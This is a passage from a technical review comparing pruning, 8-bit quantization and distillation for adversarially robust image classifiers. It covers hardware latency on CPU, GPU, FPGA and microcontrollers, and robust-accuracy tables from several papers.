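The best hardware comparison of pruning and quantization uses radar images. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained three networks, then removed channels, rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits, or did both. They removed one channel at a time, favouring those that would save the most on the target hardware and mattered least to the network's output. The table shows the results for AlexNet, an older image classifier, on images of ground vehicles. Robust accuracy is measured under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, and times are per image. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers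 can rearrange to suit a particular network.

| Version | Size | Robust accuracy | CPU | GPU | FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 228 MB | 75.4% | 10.9 ms | 1.08 ms | – |
| 8 bits | 57 MB | 74.7% | 1.4 ms | 0.41 ms | 0.98 ms |
| Channels removed | 50 MB | 73.9% | 4.5 ms | 0.98 ms | – |
| Both | 12.5 MB | 73.1% | 1.3 ms | 0.40 ms | 0.22 ms |

At similar sizes, the 8-bit network was more than three times as fast as the pruned one on the CPU and more than twice as fast on the GPU. Pruning cut the arithmetic by two thirds but GPU time by only 9%, because GPU software handles irregular channel counts poorly. Wickramasinghe and colleagues configured the FPGA to match the pruned network, and there pruning made the 8-bit version 4.5 times as fast.

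The two middle rows differ in robust accuracy by only about 19 of the 2,425 test images. But across three networks and two datasets, quantization alone kept at least as much robust accuracy as pruning alone in all six cases, and gave the smaller network in five. It also required no retraining, while the pruned networks had ten more epochs of adversarial training. Pruning stopped once robust accuracy had fallen by more than 5% of its starting value, so these results don't show how much further pruning could go. The tests relied on PGD, which might overstate the robustness of the 8-bit networks.

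Low precision doesn't always save time. When *AERIAL* ran 8-bit networks for brain recordings on a small Nvidia computer, one became 26% faster and another took 2.09 times as long. The slower one probably lost time because part of it still ran at 32 bits and the device had to convert between formats.

*AERIAL* also tested pruning, without adversarial training. Removing half of the slower network's weights changed its accuracy under PGD by less than a point, as did rounding to 8 bits. With 70% removed, accuracy under attack was 24.0%, the highest of all, but clean accuracy had fallen from 57% to 26%, close to chance for four classes. Ranking the networks by retention alone would put this one first, even though it is useless.

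On microcontrollers, the evidence is mostly about quantization. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, converted small image classifiers to the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that these chips use. Every defence that worked at full precision also worked after conversion. For an adversarially trained ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, however, converting to 8 bits raised accuracy from 66.0% to 79.0% under the version of Square Attack that limits the change to each colour value, and lowered it from 63.5% to 54.0% under the version that limits the Euclidean distance from the original image. Neither version uses gradients, but an 8-bit network's confidence scores change in coarse steps, which may make the attack's search harder.

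Adversarial training suits microcontrollers because it adds no computation after training. *TinyML Security* (2024) finds that defences which clean up each image before classifying it often need more computation than these devices can spare. Comparable measurements of robust networks on phones are hard to find.

### Pruning with the large network as teacher

Pruning and distillation can be combined. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, start with a published robust network and prune it gradually, training the pruned version to match the original's probabilities on clean images. The original is the teacher, and the student starts with the teacher's weights. Like Ye and colleagues, they use ADMM to enforce the sparsity limit.

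They also add a penalty based on HSIC, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. If $z_l$ is the output of layer $l$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_x \sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(x, z_l) \;-\; \lambda_y \sum_l \mathrm{HSIC}(y, z_l)$$

The first term penalizes information in the layers about the image $x$, including details that an attacker could change. The second rewards information about the label $y$.

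The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-34-10 that scored 52.61% before pruning. For the last two rows, attacked images replaced 20% of the clean training images.

| Method | 1/4 of weights | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, clean images | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's probabilities, clean images | 48.26% | 44.87% | 42.01% |
| The same, with the HSIC penalty | 49.03% | 46.09% | 43.33% |
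| The same, with 20% attacked images | 51.07% | 50.07% | 48.44% |
| HYDRA, with 20% attacked images | 48.09% | 48.09% | 47.74% |

Most of the benefit comes from the teacher's probabilities. Adding some attacked images helps more as the network shrinks, with a gain of 5.1 points for a network with a sixteenth of the weights. The comparison with HYDRA is somewhat unfair because HYDRA normally trains only on attacked images. When all the training images were attacked, Jian and colleagues' method no longer beat both rivals on every measure for one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

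Starting with the teacher's weights seems to matter a great deal when training uses no attacked images. Goldblum and colleagues' MobileNetV2, trained from scratch on clean images, reached only 21.69% under twenty-step PGD. Jian and colleagues' network with a sixteenth of the weights reached 47.19% under the same kind of attack. The teachers and methods also differ, but probably not enough to explain the 25-point gap.

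Jian and colleagues also trained narrower WideResNets from scratch with about as many parameters as the pruned networks. At a sixteenth of the original size, the pruned network was 10.47 points more robust, which implies that the narrow one scored about 32.9%. This is a weak baseline, because the MobileNetV2 that Zi and colleagues trained without a teacher reached 47.17% with fewer than the narrow network's roughly 2.9 million parameters. Most of the 10-point gain could come from poor training of the narrow network.

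### An estimate at two storage budgets

Jian and colleagues' networks allow a rough comparison with Zi and colleagues' distilled students, because both groups started with a WideResNet-34-10 that scored about 53% under AutoAttack. The scores marked "about" assume that 8-bit storage does not reduce robustness, as PGD tests on smaller networks suggest.

| Network | Storage | Robust accuracy | Multiply-adds |
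|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, 8 bits | 46 MB | about 53% | 13.3 billion |
| Distilled ResNet-18, 32 bits | 45 MB | 51.5% | 1.1 billion |
| WideResNet-34-10 with 1/4 of weights, 32 bits | 51–52 MB | 51.1% | At least 3.3 billion |
| Distilled ResNet-18, 8 bits | 11 MB | about 51% | 1.1 billion |
| Distilled MobileNetV2, 32 bits | 9 MB | 50.2% | 0.19 billion |
| WideResNet-34-10 with 1/16 of weights, 32 bits | 14–17 MB | 48.4% | At least 0.83 billion |

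At around 46 MB, the three routes are within two points of each other, but the quantized WideResNet needs at least twelve times as much arithmetic as the distilled ResNet-18. At the smaller budget, the distilled MobileNetV2 is ahead on all three measures, though the pruned network would be smaller if it used 8 bits.

The small differences in robust accuracy aren't reliable. Jian and colleagues measured 52.34% for a published TRADES network, and Zi and colleagues measured 53.08% for what appears to be the same network. This 0.74-point discrepancy is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the distilled ResNet-18 and the network with a quarter of its weights.

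### Optimizing all the steps together

Engineers often compress in sequence: train a robust network, prune it, fine-tune it and round the weights. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, put all the compression steps into one problem, which they call ATMC. Each layer's weight matrix $W$ takes the form

$$W = UV + C$$

Training minimizes the loss under attack while limiting the total number of non-zero entries in $U$, $V$ and $C$ over all layers. With $b$ bits, each matrix can also contain at most $2^b$ different non-zero values, which are learned during training.

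Factorization saves storage because a product of small matrices can describe a large one. A column of 100 numbers times a row of 100 numbers gives 10,000 entries from 200 stored values. $C$ allows for individual weights that don't fit such a pattern. ATMC again uses ADMM, with one copy of the weights that meets the sparsity limit and another that meets the limit on distinct values.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255 for a ResNet-34 that originally had 21 million parameters. "Sequential" means training the network adversarially, then deleting the smallest weights, then fine-tuning adversarially. "Joint pruning" enforces the sparsity limit during adversarial training but doesn't use factorization.

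| Weights kept | Sequential, 32 bits | Joint pruning, 32 bits | ATMC, 32 bits | ATMC, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 48.1% |
| 0.3% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 46.5% | 44.9% |
| 0.1% | 34.0% | 35.3% | 36.1% | 35.3% |

ATMC beats the sequence by 2 to 4 points at 32 bits, and most of the gain comes from joint pruning, not factorization. For a ResNet-101 attacked at 4/255, the advantage grew from 2.6 points with 0.5% of the weights kept to 10.9 points with 0.08% kept.

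Including the rounding in training also matters most when very few weights remain. On photographs of house numbers, Gui and colleagues compared 8-bit ATMC with a version that trained at 32 bits and rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels afterwards. ATMC was 1.0 point more robust with 1% of the weights kept and 5.0 points more robust with 0.1% kept.

Their results also allow a comparison at equal storage. ATMC with 0.5% of the weights at 8 bits scored 48.1%, while ATMC with 0.3% at 32 bits scored 46.5%. Gui and colleagues' size measure leaves out the positions of the weights. If each position takes $p$ bits, the 8-bit network is smaller when

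$$5(8+p) < 3(32+p)$$

which means $p < 28$. A good code needs only about 10 bits per position at this sparsity, so the 8-bit network is both smaller and more robust. This fits the theory that many coarse weights can be as useful as fewer precise ones. The evidence is limited because the attack was the same weak PGD used in training.

### Comparisons across papers that don't work

ATMC's 48.8% with about 106,000 weights isn't directly comparable with the distilled MobileNetV2's 50.2% with 2.3 million, because the first score comes from seven-step PGD and the second from the stricter AutoAttack. Costa and Pinto list 73.2% under AutoAttack for their adversarially trained 8-bit ResNet-8, but they made the adversarial examples on the full-precision version. They couldn't run AutoAttack's whole ensemble directly on the 8-bit version because that format gives no exact gradient. Their score therefore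 measures how well attacks transfer from the full-precision network to the 8-bit one, and it isn't comparable with a leaderboard score.

Differences in the starting network distort comparisons just as much. HARP's ResNet-18 keeps 1% of its weights and scores about 45.5%, while the best distilled ResNet-18s score about 54%. The distilled networks have 100 times as many weights and learned from much more robust teachers, so the gap doesn't show that distillation itself is 9 points better. A ResNet-18 variant trained on 100 million generated images scores 58.50%, but this isn't evidence against compression, since most compressed networks trained on only 50,000.

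The choice of checkpoint can also shift a score by several points. Jian and colleagues choose theirs by its average loss on clean and attacked images, while Lee and Chung's scores seem to come from the end of training. Dividing by the large network's score doesn't correct for any of these differences.

### Which route suits which device

Distillation suits designers who can choose any architecture, especially when speed matters most. Its main drawback is training time. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours on one graphics card to distill a MobileNetV2 with ARD, about as long as ordinary adversarial training. A faster version took 5 hours, but the student's PGD accuracy fell from 50.4% to 37.1%. Mousavi and colleagues' ProARD can pick students for many different devices while staying under a limit on arithmetic. It predicts their robust accuracy with a typical error of 0.7 points, but it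 doesn't account for measured latency.

The best distillation method can depend on the student's size. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) found that learning from two teachers worked about as well as a rival method when students had at least a quarter of the teacher's 46 million parameters, but smaller students did better with the rival method. Even so, their accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 51.8% with 11 million parameters to 44.3% with 1 million.

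Pruning suits designers who need to keep the large network's structure, or who have its weights but lack the resources for a full round of adversarial training. Removing channels is the better choice for speed, particularly on an FPGA. On a smaller FPGA comparable to those used in spacecraft, Wickramasinghe and colleagues cut the 8-bit AlexNet's time per image from 2.55 to 0.49 milliseconds by pruning it, which lowered robust accuracy by 3.1 points.

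Quantization is the natural choice when memory is limited and retraining is impractical. At 8 bits the saving is only fourfold, so a 46-million-parameter network still won't fit on most microcontrollers. But quantization combines well with the other routes. A distilled MobileNetV2 would take only 2.3 MB at 8 bits.

The order of the steps can matter when combining routes, because each step changes which functions the network can represent, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out. Rounding a distilled student to 8 bits at the end is probably safe. For a network with very few weights left, Gui and colleagues' results favour rounding during adversarial training.
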